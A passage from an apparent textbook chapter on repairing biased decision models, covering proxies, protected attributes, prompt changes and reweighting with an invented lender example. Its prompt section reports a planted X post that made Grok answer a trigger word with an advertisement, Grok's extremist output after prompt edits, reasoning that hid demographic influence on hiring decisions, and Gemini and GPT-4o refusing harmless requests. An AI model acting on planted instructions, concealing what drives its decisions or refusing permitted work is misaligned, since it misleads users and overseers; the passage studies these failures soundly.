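In 2019 the US housing department proposed a rule that would have let a lender defend its model by proving that it did not rely on close substitutes for protected attributes. The final 2020 rule left out this defense. The defense would have failed for the hypothetical lender whose only input is an obvious proxy, but it could have cleared a lender that produced the same gap using fifty weak proxies.

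Gillis proposes that regulators examine outcomes instead. A regulator would run a lender's pricing rule on a fixed set of hypothetical borrowers, then check whether similar borrowers get similar terms and whether the gaps between groups are larger or smaller than under the lender's previous method.

*Algorithmic Discrimination and Input Accountability under the Civil Rights Acts* defends the opposite approach, which applies a statistical test to each input. The test separates the part of an input that predicts the outcome, such as repayment, from the part that does not. If the second part is correlated with a protected attribute, the lender may not use the input. Neighbourhood would fail in the invented city. Gillis objects that traditional inputs would probably fail too, which could leave lenders unable to tell borrowers apart. An advantage of the test is that a lender can use it to find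 out what is forbidden before building a model, whereas Gillis deliberately leaves open how large a gap in results is too large.

Testing the invented lender's results would show that it approves 80% of A and 20% of B. But the lender could reply that the groups are not similar, because its records list 60% of A and 40% of B as having repaid. A regulator who took "similar" to mean "equally likely to repay, according to the records" would accept that answer.

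## Adding input features

A model whose only input is an applicant's neighbourhood cannot distinguish reliable applicants from unreliable ones in the same neighbourhood. Moving the threshold doesn't help, and removing the neighbourhood leaves the model with even less information. The lender can instead add a new input that helps distinguish them.

Owners add inputs to a failed model for two reasons. They may want to replace a crude proxy with a direct measure, as when a lender looks at how applicants pay their bills instead of where they live. Or they may want the model to account for a real difference between groups, which can require adding the protected attribute itself. Either change normally requires retraining.

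### A verified payment record

Suppose the lender obtains a verified record of rent and utility payments for every past borrower and every new applicant. In the invented city, the people with clean records are exactly those who would repay a loan. The lender retrains its model on neighbourhood and payment record, but not group. The training labels come from its loan records, which still list 40 of B's good payers as defaulters.

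| Neighbourhood and payment record | Applicants in A | Applicants in B | Repaid, according to matching loan records | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North, clean | 384 | 24 | 400 of 408 | 0.98 | Approve |
| South, clean | 96 | 96 | 160 of 192 | 0.83 | Approve |
| North, not clean | 256 | 16 | 0 of 272 | 0 | Refuse |
| South, not clean | 64 | 64 | 0 of 128 | 0 | Refuse |

The lender now approves 480 people in A and 120 in B, which is 60% of each group and exactly the people who would repay. The false training labels lower the scores of reliable applicants, but not below the threshold of 0.55. If the false labels covered more than 45% of the people with clean records in the South, the lender would refuse everyone there. The errors still affect prices. At the break-even interest rates used earlier, a reliable borrower pays 5% in the South and 0.5% in the North.

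The repair also depends on good payers having a record. If only 60 of B's 120 good payers have one, perhaps because the others pay their rent in cash, the model can't distinguish the other 60 from people who missed their payments. The lender then approves 60 of the 200 people in B, or 30%, while A's approval rate stays at 60%.

The lender could treat "no record" as a separate value. Suppose half of B's bad payers have no record either. The value then covers 100 people, all in B, which makes it a proxy for membership of B. Of these people, 60 would repay, but the loan records show only 40 repaying. Their score is therefore 0.40, the same as the original model gave everyone in B, so the lender refuses them.

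Applicants might fill gaps in the input data themselves by sending in rent receipts. *Test-Time Collective Action* (Bhange, Aïvodji and Creager, 2026) found that users of image classifiers could correct some errors by altering their own pictures, but it notes that system owners' incentives may differ when a system distributes a limited resource.

### Better information about some borrowers

Missing inputs can hurt one group more than another even if every training label is correct. Reich (2021), in *Resolving the Disparate Impact of Uncertainty*, explains why with a simple model. Let a be a person's true ability to repay, μ the average ability in that person's group, and γ the share of the variation in ability within the group that the lender's score captures. The person's expected score is

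(1 − γ)μ + γa.

The less the lender knows about people, the closer their scores are to their group's average. This happens even if the lender doesn't know which group they belong to, as long as inputs such as income reflect the difference between the groups' averages.

Two loan applicants each have an ability of 1, on a scale where anyone above 0 would repay. One belongs to a group whose average ability is 0, and the other to a group whose average is −1. If γ is 0.5 for both groups, their expected scores are 0.5 and 0. If the lender learns more about the second group and raises its γ to 0.8, the second applicant's expected score rises to 0.6.

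Reich also proves a more general result for groups that repay at different rates. When predictions are imperfect, good payers in the group that repays less often can have an equal chance of approval only if the group makes up a larger share of approvals than of good payers, or if the lender's decisions about it are more accurate. The lender can meet the first condition by lowering the group's threshold and the second by collecting more data about its members.

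To compare the two, Reich simulated a lender with data from a US Census survey. The outcome was whether people paid their rent, mortgage and utilities. Among those who had studied beyond high school, 93% did, compared with 89% of the rest. The first model used only assets, debt and income, not education, but at every cut-off it approved a smaller share of the good payers in the less educated group than in the more educated group.

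Reich then gave the model more data about the less educated group alone, including details of household finances, food security and participation in social programmes. The mean squared error of its predictions for that group fell modestly, from 0.098 to 0.092, but this was enough to affect approvals once the simulated lender chose its most profitable cut-offs. With a separate, lower cut-off for the less educated group, the lender became stricter overall, and the approval rate for good payers rose in that group and fell in the other until the two were equal. With more data as well, the rate rose further for the less educated group and hardly changed for the other. It did not rise further when the lender lost little from a default and so approved nearly everyone, because more accurate scores are also more spread out, which can push some people below a low cut-off.

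Collecting the data costs money, and a lender that collects it for only one group has to know who belongs to that group. Some of the data would be hard to use, since Regulation B restricts American lenders from counting the receipt of public assistance in a credit score.

Evidence from actual mortgages supports the same conclusion. In *How Costly Is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) found that American credit scores predict default less precisely for historically under-served groups, mainly because their credit files are sparse rather than because the model omits protected attributes. They estimated that equally precise scores would reduce the gap in approval rates by about half. Like Reich's result, this is a projection from a model, not a trial with a lender that added new data.

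### Heart risk without race

Medicine has an example of replacing race with a more direct measure. American doctors estimate a patient's ten-year risk of heart attack or stroke to help decide whether to prescribe statins, which lower cholesterol. The equations they had used since 2013 included race. In 2023 the American Heart Association developed new equations without race, called PREVENT. According to *Impact of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk Equations on Statin Eligibility by Subgroup*, PREVENT instead uses a social-deprivation index for the patient's ZIP code to capture the social conditions that affect health.

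The index is optional. *Systematic examination of the PREVENT equations for cardiovascular disease risk* lists it, along with two laboratory measurements, only for the expanded equations. The base equations use age, cholesterol, blood pressure, kidney function, diabetes, smoking and medication, and have separate versions for women and men.

The developers fitted PREVENT to data on 3.2 million adults. *Bridging the Gap in Racial/Ethnic Disparities* reports that a later test on more than 361,000 patients found its predictions accurate across racial and ethnic groups. *External Validation of the American Heart Association PREVENT Cardiovascular Disease Risk Equations* (Scheuermann, Brown and colleagues, 2024) compared PREVENT with the 2013 equations on a sample representing 172.9 million Americans. PREVENT ranked people by their risk of a fatal event more accurately, and its predicted rates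 of these events were closer to the actual rates.

These results are good evidence that doctors can do without race here, but weak evidence that the index helps. PREVENT changed the training data and several inputs at once, so the comparison cannot show how much each contributed. About 80% of the people in the data were white, and the developers built the version with the index on a smaller subset, as *Prognostic value of PREVENT, PCE, and social determinants of health* points out. The index is closer than race to what matters, but it is still a proxy because it gives everyone in a ZIP code the same value, so a poor patient in a rich area looks well off.

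Changing the score also requires reviewing the threshold. The older equations tended to overestimate risk, so a doctor who switches to PREVENT but keeps the old threshold will prescribe statins to fewer people.

### The case for including race or sex

Sometimes a protected attribute improves the prediction and no better measure is available. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues argued in *Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) that a model should then include the attribute as an input. This paper is different from the 2025 work of the same title cited earlier.

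Suppose a college wants students who will do well and also wants to admit more students from a disadvantaged group. However many places it gives each group, it does best by admitting the people in that group who are most likely to succeed, so it needs the most accurate predictions it can get. Hiding race from the model can make the ranking within each group worse, and it doesn't create extra places for the disadvantaged group. A preference for fairness should therefore affect each group's admission threshold but not the prediction. In the paper's college admissions example, including race could improve both fairness and the performance of the admitted students. American lenders and employers can't follow all of this advice, because the law restricts group-specific thresholds.

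Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, argue for including sex in recidivism scores such as COMPAS. In many places, women reoffend less often than men of the same age with similar criminal histories, so a score that ignores sex overstates women's risk. Among people with a COMPAS score of seven in Broward County, Florida, fewer than 50% of women reoffended, compared with more than 60% of men. Women with a score of seven reoffended about as often as men with a score of five.

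This matters when courts decide whom to detain before trial. If preventing a crime is worth b and detaining a person costs c, detention is worthwhile when the risk is at least c/b. If b is twice c, the cut-off is 50%. A court that detained everyone with a score of seven would then detain women whose risk was too low to justify it. Adding sex as an input would let the court detain fewer people, particularly women, without reducing public safety.

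Wisconsin uses sex-specific risk tools for this reason, and its Supreme Court upheld the practice in *State v. Loomis*. But as Corbett-Davies and Goel note, the defendant challenged the use of gender on due process grounds. The court did not decide whether it violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

All these arguments assume that the recorded outcomes are correct. If the invented lender added group to neighbourhood and payment record, the scores of B's good payers would fall from 0.83 or 0.98 to 0.67, because the loan records wrongly list a third of them as defaulters. Adding group lets the model apply those false labels to B alone. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that arrests pose a similar problem, because police arrest Black and white people at different rates for the same minor offences. A recidivism score that included race could treat that difference in policing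 as a difference in behaviour, so the argument for including sex does not automatically apply to race.

### Objections to using protected attributes

One objection is that a man and a woman with identical records would get different scores. American discrimination law protects men as well as women, and white as well as Black people. *On the Legal Compatibility of Fairness Definitions* (2019) notes that many landmark discrimination cases had white male plaintiffs. It distinguishes two purposes of discrimination law: anti-classification, which means that decisions should not depend on protected attributes at all, and anti-subordination, which means that the law should stop disadvantaged groups from being kept down. Someone who holds the anti-classification view will reject sex-specific scores even if they are more accurate.

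Kim replies that a model without race is not neutral, because it reflects its developers' choices, and that correcting it takes away nothing the advantaged group was entitled to. This reply is convincing when the original scores were wrong. It is less convincing in the case of a man who would not have reoffended but whose score rises because other men reoffend.

Patients usually benefit when a model estimates their risk more accurately, whereas an accurate estimate can harm a defendant or a borrower. Manski, Mullahy and Venkataramani (2023), in *Using Measures of Race to Make Clinical Predictions*, argue that race is not a special input in clinical prediction and that doctors should use any characteristic that helps to predict illness.

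Stigma is a separate concern, since an official score that is higher for people of one race can reinforce the belief that their race itself makes them dangerous. Assigning people to groups can also hurt them directly. *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021) gives the example of gender labels, which can cause psychological harm when someone else imposes them, even if they are supposedly accurate.

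Racial categories used as inputs may also fit people badly. A review of algorithmic fairness research, described by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, found that researchers used widely varying racial categories and rarely justified them. Broad categories can hide large differences. *PREVENT Equation Performance in Asian and Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander groups*, a study of 542,848 adults, found that the equations worked well for Asian patients overall, but their accuracy varied between Asian ethnic groups. Adding a single "Asian" input would not have corrected this variation.

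### Using the attribute only in training

A possible compromise is to use the protected attribute, such as sex or race, to penalise unequal results during training, but withhold it when the model makes decisions. *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) shows that such models can harm members of the group they are meant to help.

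They first simulated an employer that had hired purely on work experience. Men had 11 years on average and women 5. Women also tended to have longer hair, which had never affected hiring. A model trained to equalise hiring rates nearly succeeded, but it did so by favouring long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience and accepted some long-haired men with less experience than that.

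The second test used about 9,000 real applications to a master's programme in computer science. Men and women had similar admission rates, so Lipton and colleagues created a bias by changing a quarter of the admitted women's training labels to "rejected". An ordinary model trained on these labels admitted women at 71.4% of the rate for men. A method for equalising the rates without using gender as an input raised that figure to 77.6%. It also turned 43 acceptances into rejections, and five of those 43 applicants were women whose other features resembled those of men.

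Separate thresholds reached 78.3% with the same accuracy, and about 100% after losing less than one further percentage point of accuracy. They also keep the order of applicants within each group, and an owner can set them so that no woman loses a place. The example involved only five women and an artificial bias, but the mechanism is general. A model that has to favour women without gender as an input will favour traits typical of women. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) adds that in this case the model rewards applicants who choose fields with more women, such as human-computer interaction, and penalises those who choose machine learning. That could discourage women from entering the fields where they are scarcest.

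### Permission to collect sensitive data

An owner who doesn't want to use a protected attribute in decisions may still need it to check whether the model discriminates. *Race-Aware Algorithms* notes that discarding demographic information makes bias harder to detect. Yet outside mortgage lending, Regulation B generally forbids American lenders to ask for an applicant's race or sex, except to test their own compliance. Auditors often have to infer these attributes from names and addresses, as Coots and colleagues did.

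European law protects some kinds of personal data especially strictly, including data on ethnic origin, religion and health. Article 10(5) of the EU's 2024 AI Act let providers of high-risk systems process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. High-risk systems include most of those used for credit scoring of individuals. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* moved this permission to a new Article 4a, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. The political agreement behind the change also extended the permission to systems that are not high-risk, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*.

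Article 4a of the EU AI Act lets a provider of a high-risk system use sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective. The law also limits re-use of the data, according to DLA Piper. The National Law Review reports that Europe's data-protection authorities had asked in January for a narrow scope and strong safeguards.

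The permission covers finding and correcting bias, so it does not entitle a lender to use ethnic origin as an input in everyday decisions. A lender that uses the data to equalise results during training faces the problem that Lipton and colleagues describe. A less intrusive method may be available if the lender only wants to measure bias. *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* shows that an auditor can estimate, for example, what share of approved applicants belongs to a group without classifying any individual.

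The same amendments also postponed the obligations for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Until then, a European lender may collect sensitive data to test its credit model for bias, but the AI Act does not require the test.

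## Changing prompts and retrieved sources

Changing the input is among the fastest ways to repair a generative model. A language model accepts any text and computes what is likely to follow it, so a company that runs a chatbot can add an input by typing a sentence. By comparison, a lender that adds a column to its table of applicants normally has to retrain its model. However, input changes to generative models are hard to confine to the requests that went wrong.

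### What the model receives besides the user's message

The user's message, x, is often a small part of the text that reaches the model. The step h can also supply:

- the system prompt, s
- a rewritten version of the message, r(x), to which the software has added detail
- documents, d(x), which a search of the web or of the company's files has returned for this message.

The model then computes

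P(next fragment | s, r(x), d(x), the answer so far).

Changing the prompt leaves the model's weights the same, but the probability of each output token depends on all the text before it, so a new sentence anywhere in that text can alter the answer. A change to the system prompt affects every conversation. A rewriting rule affects every request that meets its condition, and a limit on sources affects every question for which the search would have used the excluded sources. The owner usually has one kind of request in mind, but the change applies to other kinds too.

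It can also be hard to find out what the model received. *Position is Power* (2025) explains that system prompts take precedence over users' messages, and that companies building on another company's model can only add their own instructions after the developer's. Often nobody can see the whole text. The model could also answer differently depending on whether the same information about a user was in the system prompt or the user's message.

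### Google's image generator

In February 2024, Google added a feature to its Gemini chatbot for generating pictures of people. When users asked for pictures of German soldiers in 1943, some of the soldiers shown were Black or Asian. Google suspended the feature three weeks after launching it.

Raghavan (2024) gave Google's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. The company had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to be of one ethnicity. The tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become too cautious over time and refused harmless requests.

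Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, did not say what the tuning consisted of. Michigan Public (2024) reported that Google had fine-tuned the generator, which would be a change to its training data. Many outsiders inferred that the software was adding words about ethnicity to users' requests before the image model received them. OpenAI had set a precedent in 2022, when it announced a similar technique for its DALL-E 2 image generator. Users who asked DALL-E 2 for a person holding a sign sometimes got signs that read "black" or "female". Google did not mention rewriting requests in its explanation, so the use of this technique in Gemini remains an inference.

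A rewriting rule could cause such errors by treating details that the user left open the same way as details that the user thought were obvious. Suppose the rule adds "of varied ethnic backgrounds" to any request that mentions people but not their ethnicity. That works for "a doctor with a patient", but the rule would also change "German soldiers in 1943", where the user didn't state the ethnicity because it seemed obvious. An exception for requests that include a year would prevent this error but not a similar one with "a medieval pope".

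Deleting such a rule would take minutes, but it would bring back the narrow range of people that Google had wanted to widen. Google began letting users generate pictures of people again in August 2024, starting with paying users, and used a newer image model, Imagen 3. Because the model had changed too, outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from changed instructions.

### Grok in May and July 2025

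On 14 May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, in replies to unrelated questions on X. One user had asked about a picture of a dog and another about a baseball player, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). xAI said that someone had changed the prompt without authorisation early that morning. The change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", according to the company's statement, quoted by IT-Online.

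A day later Grok also cast doubt on the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder suggests that an instruction to distrust mainstream accounts of the first subject had also affected Grok's answers on the second. The evidence for that instruction is weak because it comes from Grok's own description of its prompt. xAI restored the earlier prompt, and by 21 May Grok was answering questions on both subjects from mainstream academic sources. xAI also promised to publish Grok's system prompts, review changes to them more strictly and monitor Grok around the clock.

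In early July, xAI changed the prompt again, this time deliberately. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that xAI told Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them. On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic messages, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

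xAI blamed a different change. According to its apology, quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), an update had reactivated outdated code for 16 hours and made Grok susceptible to extremist posts by X users. The company tested the instructions by removing parts of them and identified three harmful lines, which Willison (2025) reproduces. They described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", asked it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and asked it to reply like a human. In a thread full of hate speech, matching the tone meant producing more of it. xAI removed the code and restructured the system around it.

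The programmer Simon Willison points out in a collection of posts on xAI that the line about offending people was missing from the prompts the company had published (Willison, 2026). He had studied those prompts and at first suspected the instructions about media bias and political incorrectness. The transparency xAI had promised in May therefore did not help outsiders find the cause in July.

xAI described the faulty update as "independent of the underlying language model". That is true of the change but not of its result, which depended on how the model responded. Willison quotes the software developer Ian Bicking, who objected that a small change to the prompt could not push other companies' models into Nazism. Removing the lines took away the trigger, but a model that a few sentences about tone can push that far may respond just as badly to other sentences.

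The New York Times later isolated the effect of the prompt by asking Grok 41 political questions with system prompts that xAI had used at different times. According to The Decoder, Grok with the May prompt declined to say whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016, but with the July prompt it answered. This is stronger evidence than users' impressions because the reporters could change the prompt separately from anything else xAI changed.

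Restoring an old prompt does not always restore the old answers. In February 2025, xAI withdrew an instruction that had kept Grok from naming Elon Musk and Donald Trump as major sources of misinformation. The Decoder found that Grok's answers on the subject were still softer than before the instruction was added, and suspects that xAI was also using other controls, such as fine-tuning.

Retrieved sources caused the next problem. Grok 4, a new model released that July, has no surname, so when users asked for one it searched the web, found jokes about the previous week's incident and answered "MechaHitler". When users asked for its opinion, it sometimes looked up what Musk had said. xAI added instructions to the prompt not to trust outside sources about Grok's identity and to base opinions on independent analysis. Strangers can also put instructions in the public posts that a chatbot reads.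 Earlier that year, a user had posted instructions on X with a nonsense word, so that anyone who typed the word to Grok 3 got a poem advertising a company.

### Google's AI Overviews

AI Overviews are summaries that Google places above its search results. A language model writes them using pages the search finds. In May 2024, soon after the feature became available throughout the United States, it used a satirical article to answer "How many rocks should I eat?" and repeated a suggestion from a discussion forum to use glue to keep cheese on pizza.

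Google's *AI Overviews*, a blog post from the same month, lists the repairs. Google limited the use of satire and humour, and of users' posts where these could give misleading advice. These are input-space modifications. Google also stopped showing overviews for nonsensical questions and tightened the conditions for showing them on health topics. These restrictions are output-space modifications because they withhold the answer. Google needed such a restriction for the question about how many rocks to eat, because hardly any serious page discusses it and the search would have had almost nothing to return without the satire.

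In January 2026, Google withdrew its AI summaries for two questions about the normal range of liver blood tests. *Google ditches some AI health summaries after experts' alarm* (Gregory, 2026) reports that experts had called the information "dangerous". The summaries gave many numbers but did not account for the patient's age, sex, ethnicity or nationality, so a person with liver disease could have mistaken a bad result for a normal one.

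Google withdrew the summaries only for particular search phrases, according to Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026). At first, slightly different wordings still produced summaries. These later stopped too, but Storyboard18 reports that Google's AI Mode, a separate chatbot-style search, still offered to answer. In Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026), a Google spokesperson said the company's clinicians had found much of the information accurate and supported by good websites. If so, better sources would not have helped, because the problem was what the summaries left out.

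A larger audit, *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), examined 98,020 claims in overviews from March and April 2026 and found that the cited pages did not support 11.0% of them. Whether a claim matched its source had little to do with the source's quality. Limiting satire can keep a joke about rocks out of the model's input, but it can't stop the model from misreporting a good page. The audit did not measure the effect of the 2024 limits. Google reported content policy violations on fewer than one in 7 million queries with an overview, but that figure doesn't measure the effect either, because a wrong answer can comply with those policies.

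### Anti-bias instructions in hiring

Employers now use language models to screen CVs, and the easiest precaution against bias is to instruct the model not to discriminate. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested how well this works. They took real CVs from IT workers, changed only the names to suggest a Black or white man or woman, and asked models whether to interview each person. Each prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions, from a short reminder of the law to a detailed set of fairness principles.

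In this simple setting, the gaps between groups were close to zero. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name and location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, interview rates for Black candidates were 6 to 9 percentage points higher than those for white candidates in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In Mistral Small, an open model, the gap grew from 2 to 11 points. Across all the tests, the gaps reached 12 points and always favoured Black and female candidates. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's text made little difference.

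Asking the commercial models to reason before answering closed the gap, but also telling them to accept only the top 10% of candidates reopened it. The reasoning never mentioned race or gender, even for 63 CVs where changing the demographic signal changed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision, so an employer who read it would have found nothing wrong.

Karvonen and Marks compared the instructions with an edit to the activations inside the model. They averaged the activations for texts about each of two groups and took the direction from one average to the other, u. During use, they moved every activation v to the midpoint b along that direction:

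v′ = v − (v·u − b)u.

For example, if one group averages 3 along u and the other averages 1, the edit sets the value to 2 for everyone and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. The edit reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 points in every test. It also worked when the CV contained no name but mentioned an alumni network at a historically Black college, a cue that would remain after removing names. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 points, depending on the model.

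The edit requires access to the model's internals, so Karvonen and Marks could test it only on open models. An employer who uses GPT-4o or Claude can't apply it. The experiments also covered only two races and two genders, and most did not include a detailed job description.

The direction of the bias can also change between models. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 models as recruiters without anti-bias instructions. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, called back candidates with typically white names 2.12 percentage points more often than candidates with typically Black names. Every later model either had no significant gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points. An employer who wrote a prompt to counteract the old model's preference for white names could make the bias worse by keeping the prompt when switching to a newer model.

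### Ignoring information or removing it

Studies from 2026 compare telling a model to ignore information with withholding it. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) submitted 60 Japanese CVs to five models under male and female names. The female versions scored 0.16 points higher on average on a ten-point scale. Telling the models to disregard name and gender made no meaningful difference overall. Replacing the name with a neutral placeholder removed nearly all of the gap, but GPT-4o then refused 42% of the requests, apparently because the placeholder triggered its safety filter.

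In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) measured how instructions affect individual decisions. They wrote 65 scenarios, such as a loan application or a promotion, each with versions that varied the person's race and gender and one that omitted both. For each scenario, they compared the log-odds of "yes" with and without that information. The table gives the average distance between the two, so a model that ignored race and gender would score zero.

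| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you did not know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from those the model gave when it did not have the information. For Qwen, a distance of 1.34 means race and gender typically changed the odds of a "yes" by a factor of about 4, and a distance of 2.48 means a factor of about 12. Yet the instructions mostly reduced the average differences between groups. An employer who checked only those averages would conclude that the prompt had helped, although it had made many individual decisions more arbitrary.

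Christian and Mazor's solution was to let the model send the question, without race and gender, to a fresh copy of itself. But models that were given this option and told to ignore race and gender used the copy in only 24% to 30% of cases, so it would be safer for the owner's software to remove the information every time.

Instructing a model to be fair sometimes helps. In *RupeeBias*, Nair, Talaviya and colleagues (2026) asked nine models what salary an Indian computer science graduate should expect, varying one characteristic at a time, such as caste, religion or disability. Adding "Please ensure your response is fair and unbiased" reduced the salary differences in seven of the nine models in English and in eight in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. GLM 5.1 became more biased in both. Sarvam 105B improved the most, with its average difference between otherwise identical graduates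 falling from 46.8% to 34.9%. That is still a large difference, equivalent to about 1,175,000 rupees for one graduate and 825,000 for another with the same degree and marks.

*Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that two models marking students' work gave lower marks for informal writing even though the prompt told them not to.

### When a prompt change is enough

Changing the prompt or the sources fully repairs a fault that came from them. An edit to Grok's prompt caused its replies about South Africa, so restoring the old prompt was the right response. A prompt change is also reasonable when the model can already do what the owner wants and only needs an instruction, as when a user asks for a picture of people without saying what they should look like. Prompt changes are quick enough to be useful as a stopgap, too. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's prompt in 2025 while it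 was withdrawing an excessively flattering version of the model.

If the tendency comes from training, an instruction can counteract it but doesn't remove it, and the outcome can depend on details as minor as the employer's name. Owners should test the instruction in the prompts they actually use, and compare the answers with those the model gives without the sensitive information. If the answers differ, removing the information is safer than asking the model to ignore it, although other details may still reveal it.

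Suppose the invented lender replaces its scoring model with a language model that was fine-tuned on the same loan records and gives the same scores. The lender then adds an instruction to ignore the applicant's group. If the instruction worked completely, the scores would match those of a model that never received the group. If it worked halfway, each score would move halfway toward that model's score.

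| Group and neighbourhood | No instruction | Half obeyed | Fully obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, North | 0.60 | 0.594 | 0.588 |
| A, South | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| B, North | 0.40 | 0.494 | 0.588 |
| B, South | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

If the model half follows the instruction, the gap between the groups' scores in each neighbourhood falls from 0.20 to 0.10, but with a threshold of 0.55 the lender still approves everyone in A and no one in B. Even if the model follows it fully, 96 of B's 120 good payers don't get a loan, the same number as when the group was removed.

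Suppose instead that the language model has never trained on the records but looks up the group's repayment rate in them for each application. If the lender finds and corrects the 40 false entries, B's rate rises from 0.40 to 0.60 at the next lookup, and all 120 good payers get their loans. The same correction would not affect the fine-tuned model until the lender trained it again.

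## Adding or reweighting training examples

Instead of changing prompts, features or thresholds, an owner can change the training data, D, and retrain the model. The mildest change keeps every training label and alters only how many examples each group has or how much each example counts. This suits a model that fails for a group because it had few examples of that group to learn from, but wrong training labels need a different repair.

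### Why small groups get more errors

Training looks for the function with the lowest average loss. If groups A and B make up shares a and b of the examples, that average is

a × (average loss in A) + b × (average loss in B).

A group with a tenth of the examples has a tenth of the influence. In a hypothetical example, a program that classifies faces is trained on 900 faces from a large group and 100 from a small one, and it can learn one of two rules.

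| | Errors in the large group | Errors in the small group | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | 18 (2%) | 30 (30%) | 48 |
| Rule 2 | 54 (6%) | 6 (6%) | 60 |

Training picks rule 1 because it makes fewer errors overall. If each face in the small group counted double, the weighted error total would be 18 + 60 = 78 for rule 1 and 54 + 12 = 66 for rule 2, so training would pick rule 2. The large group would then have three times as many errors as before.

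Having few examples of a group also makes it hard for a model to learn how members of that group differ. *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, from the Federation of American Scientists, gives an extreme case. A face-recognition system trained on pictures of only one Black person would probably associate dark skin with that person, and would not learn to tell Black people apart. Developers can solve this problem by adding pictures of more Black people, but not by giving the existing pictures more weight.

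### Four ways to change the balance

Collecting new data adds people who were not in D before. It is the slowest method and the only one of the four that brings in new information about real people.

Resampling changes how often existing examples appear. The owner can copy examples from the small group (over-sampling) or discard some from the large one (under-sampling). *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (Tan, Shen and Chen, 2026) points out that copies add no information and can make a model fit the repeated cases too closely.

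Reweighing keeps one copy of each example and multiplies its loss by a weight. Kamiran and Calders published the standard formula in 2011. For group g and training label y, the weight is

w(g, y) = P(g) × P(y) / P(g, y),

where P(g) is the group's share of the examples, P(y) is the share with that training label, and P(g, y) is the share with both. The numerator is how common the combination would be if group and training label were unrelated. A combination that is rarer than that gets a weight above 1. After weighting, every group has the same proportion of favourable training labels. A recent variant, *IFFair* (2025), gives each example its own weight, based on an estimate of how removing it would change the model's loss on each group.

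Counterfactual augmentation adds copies of training examples with the group term swapped. For "the nurse said she was late", it adds "the nurse said he was late" with the same label, so the pronoun doesn't help the model predict the label. Swapping is harder in pictures. *DDB* (2025) uses an image generator to edit pictures, then removes the faulty results. Many pictures in its "dog" class contained a tiny dog or none at all, and the generator spoiled these when editing them.

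### Rebalancing the lender's records

The invented lender now uses a model whose only input is neighbourhood. Group A has 800 training records and group B has 200, so the lender copies B's records until each appears four times.

| Training data | Score, North | Score, South | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original records | 0.588 | 0.50 | Approve the North only |
| Each B record appears four times | 0.56 | 0.44 | Approve the North only |
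| Kamiran and Calders' weights | 0.56 | 0.56 | Approve everyone |

Copying the records changes no decision and makes the South look worse. The 40 good payers wrongly recorded as defaulters become 160 false entries, and most of the copies are of people in the South. Collecting 600 new records on B would have the same effect if they came from the same source with the same error rate.

Reweighing works better here. It gives repaid loans a weight of 1.4 in B and 0.93 in A, and recorded defaults a weight of 0.73 in B and 1.1 in A. Both groups then have a weighted repayment rate of 56%, so neighbourhood no longer predicts repayment in the weighted data. All 120 good payers in B get loans, although the false entries remain in the data.

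That success depends on the groups really repaying at the same rate, which the lender doesn't know to be true. If B's true rate were 40%, the same weights would hide a real difference, and the lender would approve 120 people in B who would default. The result is also as fragile as under equalised odds, because a score of 0.56 is barely above the threshold. And the lender has to know each past borrower's group, which Regulation B often forbids it to ask about.

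Counterfactual augmentation adds a copy of every record with the group swapped. It would apply to the lender's original model, which received the group as an input. There, it gives both groups a score of 0.588 in the North and 0.50 in the South. The lender got the same scores by removing the group from the inputs, so the method does not protect against a proxy.

### The follow-up to Gender Shades

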